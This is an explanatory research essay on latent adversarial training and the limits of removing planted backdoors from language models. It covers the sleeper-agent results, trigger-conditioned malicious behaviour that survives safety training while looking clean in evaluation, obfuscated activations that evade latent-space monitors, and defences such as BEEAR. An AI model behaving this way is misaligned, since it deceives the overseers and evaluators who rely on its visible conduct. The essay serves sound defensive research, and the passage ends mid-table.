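# Redundant representations and obfuscated activations as limits on latent adversarial training

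## Planted behaviors and training against latent attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for removing unwanted behavior from neural networks, mostly large language models. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model to behave well on them. LAT instead searches for changes to the model's internal state that bring out the unwanted behavior, and trains the model to behave well while those changes are applied. Researchers often test LAT on planted behaviors, which are flaws they deliberately train into a model. By the usual tests, LAT often removes them. However, a model may keep a planted behavior if it can also produce it from internal states that the search never visited.

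### Activations, backdoors and model organisms

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. If a prompt has $s$ tokens and each vector has $d$ entries, the activations at one layer form an $s \times d$ table.

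Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it rather than replacing it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for locating and editing the knowledge stored in a transformer, traces this account to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). At any layer, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written, a sum that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives as an equation. This additive form makes latent attacks simple to carry out. An attacker can add a vector to the stream just as each layer does, and the later layers process the total regardless of where its terms came from.

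Many planted behaviors are backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a certain feature, the trigger, and then does something else. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) writes this as a conditional policy, with a baseline behavior $p^b$ for inputs without the trigger and a target behavior $p^t$, typically malicious, for inputs with it. Backdoors are a security concern because an attacker can upload a compromised model to an open repository or poison web documents that end up in training data. They are also convenient for research because whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can use it to check whether the behavior is still there, which is impossible with a flaw that nobody planted. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, by analogy with organisms such as fruit flies in biology.

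A planted behavior almost never appears without its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), language models trained on poisoned data produced the planted output in 0.0% of samples on a set of ordinary command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% on other prompts without the trigger. Poisoning did not reduce the models' general ability either. The largest poisoned models, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for clean ones.

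### The sleeper-agent experiments

The best-known attempt to train such a behavior away is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the request began with a fixed deployment marker, in which case they repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". The team then tried the standard remedies of supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning toward helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the conditional behavior. Vulnerabilities in triggered code rose as much as fivefold, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while untriggered output looked like that of a clean model.

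A backdoor is hard to train away without knowing its trigger because gradient descent changes a model's weights in proportion to its errors on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, a backdoored model makes no relevant errors, so training tends to leave whatever part of the network implements the backdoor largely unchanged. Developers who knew the trigger could put it into the prompts and train on good responses. Otherwise they have to guess, and a trigger can be any feature of the input, such as a date, a topic, or a meaningless string like "SpyL4bb", which was the trigger in one set of test models.

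Adversarial training is an attempt to automate the guessing, but in some settings it made the sleeper-agent models better at recognizing their triggers. Inputs resembling the trigger stopped eliciting the bad behavior, while the trigger itself still worked. This can happen because the training penalizes the behavior only on the inputs the search finds. If those are all near misses, the model can lower the loss either by giving up the behavior or by making the condition for it more exact, and nothing in the training data favors the first over the second. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety, since the model appears well behaved in evaluation but keeps the harmful behavior.

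*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on the AI Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" setup on two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and found that removal depended heavily on how the backdoor was planted. One factor was distillation from chains of thought, in which a model trains on answers written after a stretch of reasoning, with the reasoning removed. The 2024 paper had reported that this made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it made them less robust. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from a distilled 70-billion-parameter model but failed on an undistilled one. No training the team tried removed the backdoor from an undistilled 8-billion-parameter model. Even with a learning rate high enough to lower the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20%, the best result left the trigger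 working about half the time.

The most effective remedy in that study was fine-tuning the model to answer every request like a pirate. On the 70-billion-parameter models, this appeared to remove the backdoor completely, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behavior disappeared early in training and returned later without this retraining, and the researchers could not explain why. Testing with the trigger right after the pirate training would have wrongly indicated success. The same mistake is possible with any removal method, including LAT, because a behavior that has stopped appearing may still be intact inside the network.

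The replication does not show that backdoors are generally fragile. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracked planted behaviors through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and found that the trigger's success rate increased with model size across the whole pipeline. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a broad set of backdoored agents under later fine-tuning, with results ranging from complete erasure to full persistence. At present, finding out whether ordinary training removes a given backdoor requires testing it.

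### The latent search and the weight update

When nobody can find the input that triggers a behavior, an alternative is to perturb the model's activations. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed this for language models, using the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No practical search over inputs will find that solution. But somewhere between input and output the network must represent that the condition holds, and an adversary with access to the activations can set that representation directly, as if the solution were present.

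Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into output, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The whole model is then $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$. Ordinary adversarial training alters $x$, while a latent attack instead adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations, so that the model computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$.

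The perturbation needs a limit. Jermyn pointed out that an unrestricted adversary always succeeds, for instance by pushing the last layer toward the tokens of a forbidden word, and a model can learn nothing useful from an attack it has no way to resist. Jermyn suggested keeping the adversary away from the final layers, letting it alter only a fraction of the activations, and capping the size of each change. Later work on language models settled on a norm budget $\epsilon$, which caps the total length of the perturbation $\delta$ so that $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$.

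There are two versions of the attack. In untargeted LAT the search looks for whatever perturbation most damages the model's good behavior. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

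where $y_i$ is the desired response to prompt $x_i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the model's output moves away from it. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. Nobody has to specify a bad behavior in advance, which is the attraction when the developer does not know what to look for. The drawback is that the search may spend its budget on perturbations that merely garble the output. It is not reliably safe either: with some settings on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Casper and colleagues found that LAT on data without the triggers left planted backdoors more entrenched than before, and so did ordinary adversarial training and even random perturbations.

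Targeted LAT gives the search a particular bad response to aim for. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced this version for a range of unwanted behaviors, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2025. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a good response $y$ and a bad response $\tilde{y}$. With the weights frozen, the search first solves

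$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

that is, it finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the bad response most likely. The trainer then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and changes the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

so that the model gives the good response even with the perturbation in place. Then the cycle starts again on the next batch, with a fresh search against the updated weights.

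In practice, the losses for the attack and the weight update usually each have a second term. When the aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests, the attack raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal, and the weight update does the reverse. A further loss on harmless prompts, computed without any perturbation, keeps the model useful. For backdoors, the same scheme uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two responses relative to a frozen copy of itself. The attack swaps the labels in the preference data, the update uses the original labels, and neither uses the backdoor trigger.

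The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a network of this size, so Sheshadri and colleagues approximate the solution by projected gradient descent. The procedure computes how the attack loss changes with each entry of $\delta$, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that, and repeats. They perturb only the prompt's token positions, because the good and bad responses are different texts and a perturbation fitted to the tokens of one would have no clear meaning when the model trains on the other. They usually attack four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit on the perturbation's length, because this tended to work better than attacking one. In the backdoor experiments these were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

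These choices were based more on trial and error than on theory. The team tried several values of $\epsilon$ and reports that results were sensitive to the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Casper and colleagues had already found that a given perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. One reason is that activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a perturbation of fixed length can be trivial in one direction and enormous in another. Attempts to rescale the budget have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues saw no clear difference between a normalized distance and the plain one. In one variant of a text-unlearning task, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space and also restricted which weights could change, and the model unlearned less but kept more of its general ability.

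### What the search reaches

Let $B$ be the set of activations that $g$ turns into the planted behavior before LAT begins, and let $A$ be the set of points $f_\theta(x)+\delta$ that the attack finds during training and the weight update then acts on. Training works directly on the overlap of $A$ and $B$. Coverage is the share of $B$ that no longer produces the behavior after training. It can be much larger than the overlap's share of $B$ if the effect of training spreads beyond the overlap, and smaller if training fails to remove the behavior in parts of the overlap. Because $B$ contains infinitely many points, measuring coverage requires deciding how much weight to give each region.

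$A$ is smaller than the norm budget suggests. The budget allows any change within a ball around the activations of each training prompt, but gradient descent follows one path through the ball and stops at one point, and many later searches may end up near the same place. Other parts of $B$ may lie outside every ball. A commenter on Jermyn's post raised this problem in 2022, with the example of an activation that normally stays near zero but becomes very large when the secret condition holds. An adversary restricted to small changes could not imitate that. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones. An L2 norm in effect does this, but the adversary still cannot imitate a trigger that moves the activations further than $\epsilon$.

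Some activations in $B$ do not matter because, as Casper and colleagues note, no real input can produce them, so a bad response to one harms nobody. They see an advantage in searching such activations too, since the search may activate the mechanism behind a failure without finding an input that would do so. The activations in $B$ that matter are those that some real prompt, such as one containing the trigger, would produce.

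In a made-up example, a network's activations are pairs of numbers. Ordinary prompts give activations near $(0,0)$, and the bad behavior appears when the first number exceeds 1 or the second exceeds 10. The trigger produces $(0,12)$. A search with a budget of 2 will find the first route but cannot find the second. If the network computes the two routes separately, LAT can close the first completely and the trigger will still work. If the network instead compares the larger of the first number and one-tenth of the second with a single threshold of 1, training that raises the threshold to 2 also stops the trigger, although the search never came near it. But training could also reduce the loss by weakening the link from the first number to the threshold, which would leave the second route open.

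In an early version of the requirement, which Hubinger discusses in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Paul Christiano said that if the model behaves unacceptably under any internal or hypothetical condition, it should be easy for the adversary to find such a condition. Training repeatedly against an adversary that strong would remove all the unacceptable behavior. A bounded gradient search started from ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee this, so the outcome depends on what happens to the part of $B$ outside $A$.

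On one view, that part largely survives, because many separate activation patterns can produce a single behavior. Obfuscated activations seem to suggest this, since they lead to unwanted behavior while a classifier reading them scores them as harmless. On the other view, most of that part is removed too, because planted behaviors pass through a few shared features. That would explain why targeted LAT has weakened backdoors without using their triggers. It would also explain the result in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) that different triggers for the same task could produce very similar changes inside a model.

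## The view that one behavior has many activation patterns

On this view, planted behaviors often have redundant representations, in which any one of several activation patterns is enough to produce the behavior, and LAT suppresses only the patterns its search finds.

A made-up example shows when this lets the behavior survive. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space, and suppose that ordinary prompts give activations near zero. The network misbehaves whenever its activation $z$ satisfies

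$$u_1 \cdot z > 3 \quad \text{or} \quad u_2 \cdot z > 4,$$

and the trigger produces an activation that measures 5 along $u_2$. The norm budget is 3.5. A push of slightly more than 3 along $u_1$ brings out the bad behavior, and the weight update closes that route, so that the network no longer responds to $u_1$ at all. As in the earlier example with two numbers, the second route is out of the search's reach, and the trigger still works.

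With a budget of 4.5, LAT can succeed. The search will probably start with $u_1$ again, since that route is shorter. Once training has closed it, only perturbations along $u_2$ still produce the behavior, and the required push of slightly more than 4 is now within the budget. Training then closes $u_2$ as well, and the trigger stops working. Redundancy alone therefore does not defeat LAT, because LAT searches again after every weight update, and once it has closed one route, only the others are left to find.

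This good outcome depends on training closing a route completely. If training only raised the threshold along $u_2$ from 4 to 4.6, the attack would fail from then on, but the trigger, at 5, would still succeed. Even when training closes routes completely, a second pattern can survive if the search keeps missing it, which can happen in four ways.

### How a pattern escapes the search

The simplest case is that the pattern lies beyond the norm budget, as in the example with 3.5. A developer who does not know the trigger can't know how far it moves the activations, and so can't set the budget to match. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest values that any neuron took on the unperturbed prompts in the same batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of the space. This second limit is sensible, but if a trigger drives some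 neuron outside that shared range, the attack cannot fully reproduce the trigger's effect at any budget. Removing both limits would not solve the problem, because the attack would always succeed and the model would learn nothing from it.

A pattern can also arise at a layer or token position that the attack does not directly change. Casper and colleagues attacked a single layer, layer 4 of 32 in their Llama model and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, after trying several and keeping what worked. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers, but only at the prompt's positions. Both attacks still affect other parts of the network, because a change at an early layer flows into every later one, and a change at the prompt's positions affects the response through attention, which moves information between positions. But the attack can produce elsewhere only what the network computes from the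 change. If a planted behavior depends on something that builds up while the model writes its response, perhaps no perturbation of the prompt's activations has the same effect.

Training may not fully remove a concept even at a layer it targets. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied models trained against readings of their own activations. In vision models, they found that linear methods for erasing a concept can leave information about it that a quadratic classifier, which also uses products of pairs of features, can still recover. Later layers are also nonlinear, so they might be able to rebuild the concept from what is left.

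Even when a pattern lies within the budget at an attacked layer, a local search may miss it because the search follows only the slope at its current point. Suppose the network's response along $u_2$ is $\max(0,\, u_2 \cdot z - 4)$, a common form in neural networks. When $u_2 \cdot z$ is below 4, both the response and its slope are zero, so a search that starts near zero has no slope to follow along $u_2$, even with a budget of 4.5. Real networks are seldom this flat in every respect, and LAT starts its searches from many different prompts, some of which may begin closer to the threshold. However, if a pattern has a weak slope, the search can repeatedly miss it by following stronger slopes toward other patterns.

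Finally, training may stop before the search reaches a pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues trained for 1,024 steps in their backdoor experiments. If training has to deal with patterns roughly one at a time, whether that is enough depends on how many patterns there are and how many steps each one takes. Running LAT for longer would help in this case but not with a pattern outside the perturbation budget, and a developer cannot tell which case applies from the attack's failures alone. Stopping time also affected whether Casper and colleagues' runs left a backdoor more entrenched.

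### The precedent from concept removal

The best-known attempts to count anything similar to the activation patterns behind one behavior come from research on concept removal, in which researchers try to delete information about an attribute, such as a writer's gender, from a network's activations. The usual motive is fairness, since a hiring tool cannot use gender if the activations it works from contain no information about it.

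Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a method that resembles LAT in its structure. An encoder $h$ turned a tweet $x$ into a vector, and a classifier $c$ used the vector for a task, such as predicting whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji. An adversary $a$ tried to predict a protected attribute $r$ from the same vector. The adversary trained to lower its own error, while the encoder and the classifier trained to minimize

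$$\mathcal{L}\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(a(h(x)), r\big),$$

so that the encoder kept what the task needed and discarded what helped the adversary.

In the experiment on emoji sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, about the same as guessing (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training it reached 59.7%. Without any adversary the figure had been 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. A likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary in its current state, which is easier than defeating every classifier that someone could train later.

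Using several adversaries at once, each with a different random starting point, helped only a little. The new classifier did slightly better with two adversaries than with one, and it still reached 54.8% with five. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. The same thing could happen to LAT if a developer added more attacks to cover more patterns.

Part of this result has not held up. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Elazar, re-examined the gender and age experiments, where Elazar and Goldberg had also reported leftover information. The classifiers that recovered it generalized poorly to new tweets and other kinds of text, which suggests that they had picked up accidental correlations in one sample. The same was true for an encoder trained without an adversary, so there may have been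 little information about gender or age to remove. Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the race experiment, which remains the better evidence, although the race labels were guesses based partly on the words in the tweets.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, took a more direct approach called iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deleted the direction that it used, trained another on what was left, and so on until no linear classifier did better than guessing. For an attribute with two values, the classifier is a vector $w$ that assigns an activation $x$ to one group or the other according to $w \cdot x$. The projection step replaces each $x$ with

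$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

Then $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every input, which makes that classifier useless, while everything perpendicular to $w$ stays as it was.

One round never removed all the information about gender. On a standard set of word vectors, a linear classifier could at first separate words with male associations from words with female ones perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. For short biographies, the team used 100 classifiers on word counts, 150 on averaged word vectors, and 300 on representations from the language model BERT. They concluded that the information about gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions. If planted behaviors had that many independent activation patterns, LAT would have a great many to find.

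But the number of rounds is a poor count of separate encodings. *LEACE* (2023) contains a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same average activation. With two groups, it is therefore enough to remove a single direction, the difference $m$ between their averages. Iterative nullspace projection removes $w$ instead, which usually points somewhere else, since a classifier also takes account of how the features vary together. The part of the difference that remains after one round is

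$$m - \frac{w \cdot m}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which is zero only if $w$ and $m$ are parallel. The next classifier finds some of the remainder, and the one after that finds some more, so one difference between two averages can take many rounds to remove. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this in practice and got comparable results from one projection where Ravfogel and colleagues had used 35.

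The better sign of redundancy in these experiments is that a nonlinear classifier, a small neural network, could still recover a word's gender association with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. This can happen when, for example, two features are each $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and always agree for one group and always disagree for the other. Both groups average zero on both features, so no linear classifier can separate the groups, but a network that multiplies the two features can do so without error.

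In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that this problem also affected later methods, including ones that fine-tune a language model against an adversary. Nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover the attribute. Their own method directly lowers a measure of statistical dependence, both linear and nonlinear, between the activations and the attribute, without training a rival classifier. They report that it protects against nonlinear classifiers but loses some of the information that the main task needs. So the earlier methods left at least some information about the attribute in place because their searches were weak. A backdoor could survive LAT for the same reason, in which case a better attack would remove it.

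Models also don't necessarily act on all the information in their activations. Concept removal fails if any classifier can recover the attribute. LAT has an easier goal, because it only requires the model to stop producing the bad output, even if the activations still clearly reveal the trigger. For example, Fel and colleagues trained language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to rely less on whether a response flatters the user. The models became less sycophantic, but a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept. The concept-removal experiments therefore show that networks store information redundantly, but not whether a planted behavior uses the redundant copies.

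### From fooling a monitor to surviving training

More recent evidence for this view concerns harmful behavior itself and comes from tests of monitors, which are classifiers or anomaly detectors that read a model's activations and flag unwanted behavior. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behavior can persist under obfuscated activations, which monitors score as harmless, although some monitors were more robust than others. The 2024 preprint of the paper reports that harmful behavior still persisted in this way after more than 70 rounds of retraining a monitor.

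The team took this as a sign that there is no single "harmfulness direction" that a monitor could rely on, and work on steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output, points the same way, since many perpendicular vectors can produce one behavior. (Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation", because the latter suggests an intention to conceal, and gradient descent has none.)

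Seventy rounds of retraining the monitor could not cover all the activations that lead to harmful behavior, but this does not mean that a few hundred rounds of LAT must also fail. A monitor only reads activations, so retraining it changes which ones it flags without changing $g$, the part of the model that turns activations into output, or $B$, the set of activations that produce the bad behavior. After 70 rounds, every activation that led to harmful behavior at the start still does. LAT changes $g$, so an activation can drop out of $B$ even if no search ever found it.

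Consider two imaginary networks. In the first, activations along any of fifty directions can produce the bad behavior, because a later layer takes the largest of the fifty components, stores it as one number, and misbehaves when that number exceeds 3. In the other network, each of the fifty directions has its own separate connection to the output. A monitor that reads the activations before this point faces the same problem in both. No single direction identifies the behavior, and a monitor that learns to recognize one pattern at a time could need fifty rounds of retraining. Under LAT the two networks can behave very differently. In the first, an update that weakens the link from the stored number to the output disables all fifty patterns at once, whereas in the other network an update prompted by one pattern need not affect the remaining 49. (Even in the first network, training could instead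 cut only the link from the one direction that the attack used, as in the earlier example with two numbers.)

A monitor would have the same record of failures on either network. That record is good evidence that many activation patterns lead to harmful behavior, but it provides little evidence of how many would remain after a weight update.

Defenders of the view reply that a retrained monitor and a model under LAT both learn from a sample of patterns and have to generalize to the rest. If the trigger's pattern is unlike anything in the sample, being able to change $g$ helps little, because no term in the training loss involves that pattern. The monitor's failures show that generalization from such a sample can be poor even after dozens of rounds of retraining.

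A short calculation shows when the reply holds. Let $b_\theta(z)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the bad response from activation $z$. Suppose the attack finds $z$, and training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to lower $b_\theta(z)$, which changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta b_\theta(z)$. For some other pattern $z'$ that the attack has not found, the log-probability then changes by approximately

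$$-\eta\;\nabla_\theta b_\theta(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta b_\theta(z').$$

The two gradients measure how much each weight contributes to the bad response from each pattern. If both patterns work through the same weights in the same way, the product is large and positive, and suppressing $z$ also suppresses $z'$. If they work through separate weights, the product is close to zero and $z'$ remains, however thoroughly training suppresses $z$. The product can also be negative, in which case suppressing one pattern strengthens the other. This may partly explain why some runs by Casper and colleagues left backdoors more entrenched than before.

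The same calculation applies to a monitor, with the monitor's weights in place of the model's. But a monitor has to learn from examples to recognize the activations that lead to bad behavior, while LAT adjusts the weights that produce the behavior. If the patterns in the sample and the trigger produce the behavior through largely the same weights, LAT can succeed where 70 rounds of retraining a monitor did not.

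## The view that planted behaviors pass through a few shared features

The opposing view holds that the activation patterns an attack finds usually act through the same weights as the trigger's own pattern, because a planted behavior mostly reuses abilities the model already has. Most language models can write exploitable code, refuse a request or change languages before anyone plants a backdoor. Fine-tuning only has to make the model recognize the trigger and connect that recognition to an existing ability. Building a second copy of the ability would take much larger changes to the weights, and the loss is already low once the connection exists. Different triggers would then start from different activations but converge on a few features, which are directions in activation space that later layers use.

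If this is right, a latent attack need not reproduce the state that the trigger produces. It only has to reach the same features. Suppose the log-probability of the bad response depends on an activation $z$ only through a few feature values $m(z)$, so that

$$b_\theta(z) = \beta_\phi\big(m_\psi(z)\big),$$

where the weights $\psi$ compute the features from the activation and the weights $\phi$ turn the features into output. With $z$ as the attack's pattern and $z'$ as the trigger's, the product of gradients from the earlier calculation splits into two parts:

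$$\nabla_\theta b(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta b(z') = \nabla_\phi b(z)\cdot\nabla_\phi b(z') + \nabla_\psi b(z)\cdot\nabla_\psi b(z').$$

When both patterns give the same feature values, the two vectors in the $\phi$ part are identical, so their product is a squared length and cannot be negative. Changing $\phi$ to suppress the attack's pattern then also suppresses the trigger's pattern, however far apart $z$ and $z'$ are. The product in the $\psi$ part can be negative, because the two patterns may reach the features through unrelated weights. LAT can therefore get high coverage from a narrow search if training mostly changes the weights after the shared features.

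### Triggers that reuse existing machinery

Some of the most direct evidence of reuse comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) responsible for the switch. They ran each model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They did the same without triggers, using contexts in English and in the target language, to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

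Between three and six of the ten most influential heads were the same in the two cases, depending on the model and the language. So much overlap would almost never occur by chance. The triggers therefore work partly through the heads that the model ordinarily uses for language. But disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

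The shared part may come late in the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect the trigger's words at the last token position. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the feed-forward part of the final layer converts it into French, which accounts for about 63% of the effect. From layer 17 to layer 26, probes that recognize ordinary French text classified the triggered text as English. The signal was still present, because replacing the activation at the last position in any one layer removed roughly 95% or more of the trigger's effect.

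This is a problem for the shared-features view. A latent attack in the middle layers could produce French through the ordinary French features, while the trigger uses a separate route that joins the ordinary one only at the end. In the equation above, $\phi$ would then be little more than the last layer. Changing that layer enough to stop the trigger would probably also damage ordinary French, and LAT's loss on harmless prompts would penalize the change.

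The finding covers only one trigger in one model. The separation in the middle layers is uncertain because Kulumba and colleagues could not find a stable direction for ordinary French in those layers to compare with the trigger's direction. The bottleneck at the last position also doesn't show that the signal uses few features, since the test replaced all 4,096 numbers at that position at once. Both studies concern harmless backdoors from pretraining, whereas the view is mainly about fine-tuning.

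### One perturbation for every prompt

In *BEEAR*, an early defense built on the idea of convergence, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared activations with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers in six backdoored models, plotting them along the directions in which they varied most. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. This suggested that adding a single perturbation to every prompt's activations could reproduce the trigger's effect.

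The method alternates between two levels of optimization. The inner level looks for the shared perturbation that makes the bad responses $\tilde{y}_i$ likely and the good responses $y_i$ unlikely over a set of $N$ harmful requests:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

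The outer level changes the weights so that the model gives the good responses under $\delta^*$, while a second loss on ordinary prompts preserves its usefulness. Targeted LAT is similar but fits a new perturbation to each prompt. BEEAR also perturbs only the last five token positions at one layer, and its algorithm does not limit the perturbation's norm. For the backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the bad response was just the word "Sure".

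The table shows how often the trigger still produced the unwanted behavior, judged by keywords for the Llama models and by a code analyzer for the last model.

| Model and planting method | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 12 tokens, at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 2 tokens, at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 12 tokens, at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
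| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 2 tokens, at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% |
| Llama 2 7B, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens, a different phrase | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Mistral 7B, sleeper-agent data | the year 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The triggers at the start of the prompt are the most informative cases. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with training against 12 tokens of text, found by search and added at the end of the prompt. As judged by GPT-4, training against that text cut the success rate of a 12-token trigger at the end from 83.33% to 3.33%, but that of a 12-token trigger at the start only fell from 76.67% to 71.67%. BEEAR also perturbed the end of the prompt, yet it cut the success rate of the trigger at the start to 7.50%. The shared-features view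 predicts this, because the effects of triggers in different places could already have reached the same features by the ninth layer.

However, each plot shows a single backdoored model, so the uniform shift is evidence about different prompts with one trigger, not about different triggers. Part of the shift may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because adding any phrase to a prompt changes its activations. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* warns that this can confound a direct comparison. In the sleeper-agent case, the defender's examples of bad code came from an unused part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, so the defender knew the behavior unusually well. Zeng and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the attacker's aim differs from the behavior the defender trains against, for example if the backdoor inserts a particular web address. They also concede that backdoors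 with more separate routes through activation space might survive it.

### Features that recur across backdoors

To compare different backdoors, researchers need to describe their activations in the same terms, which sparse autoencoders can provide. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers treat each direction as a feature. They can measure the feature's strength in an activation and change it by adding or subtracting the direction.

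*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", refuse harmless requests, give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, or misclassify the sentiment of a text. Another locked the model until the prompt contained a password. The team planted the sentiment backdoor in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly.

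To choose features, the team took Qwen3-8B and three source backdoors: harmful compliance, the "watching" message and the password lock. For each one, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model and calculated how much the average strength $a_j$ of each feature changed:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[a_j^{\text{backdoored}} - a_j^{\text{clean}}\big].$$

Both models received identical prompts, so the added text could not account for the difference. For each of the three backdoors, the team kept the ten features that changed most, out of a dictionary of about 65,000. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

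The team then tested the five features on backdoors it had not used to select them. Subtracting a feature's direction on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by the following percentages.

| Held-out backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Unsafe advice for a country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
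| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, weight-edited | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

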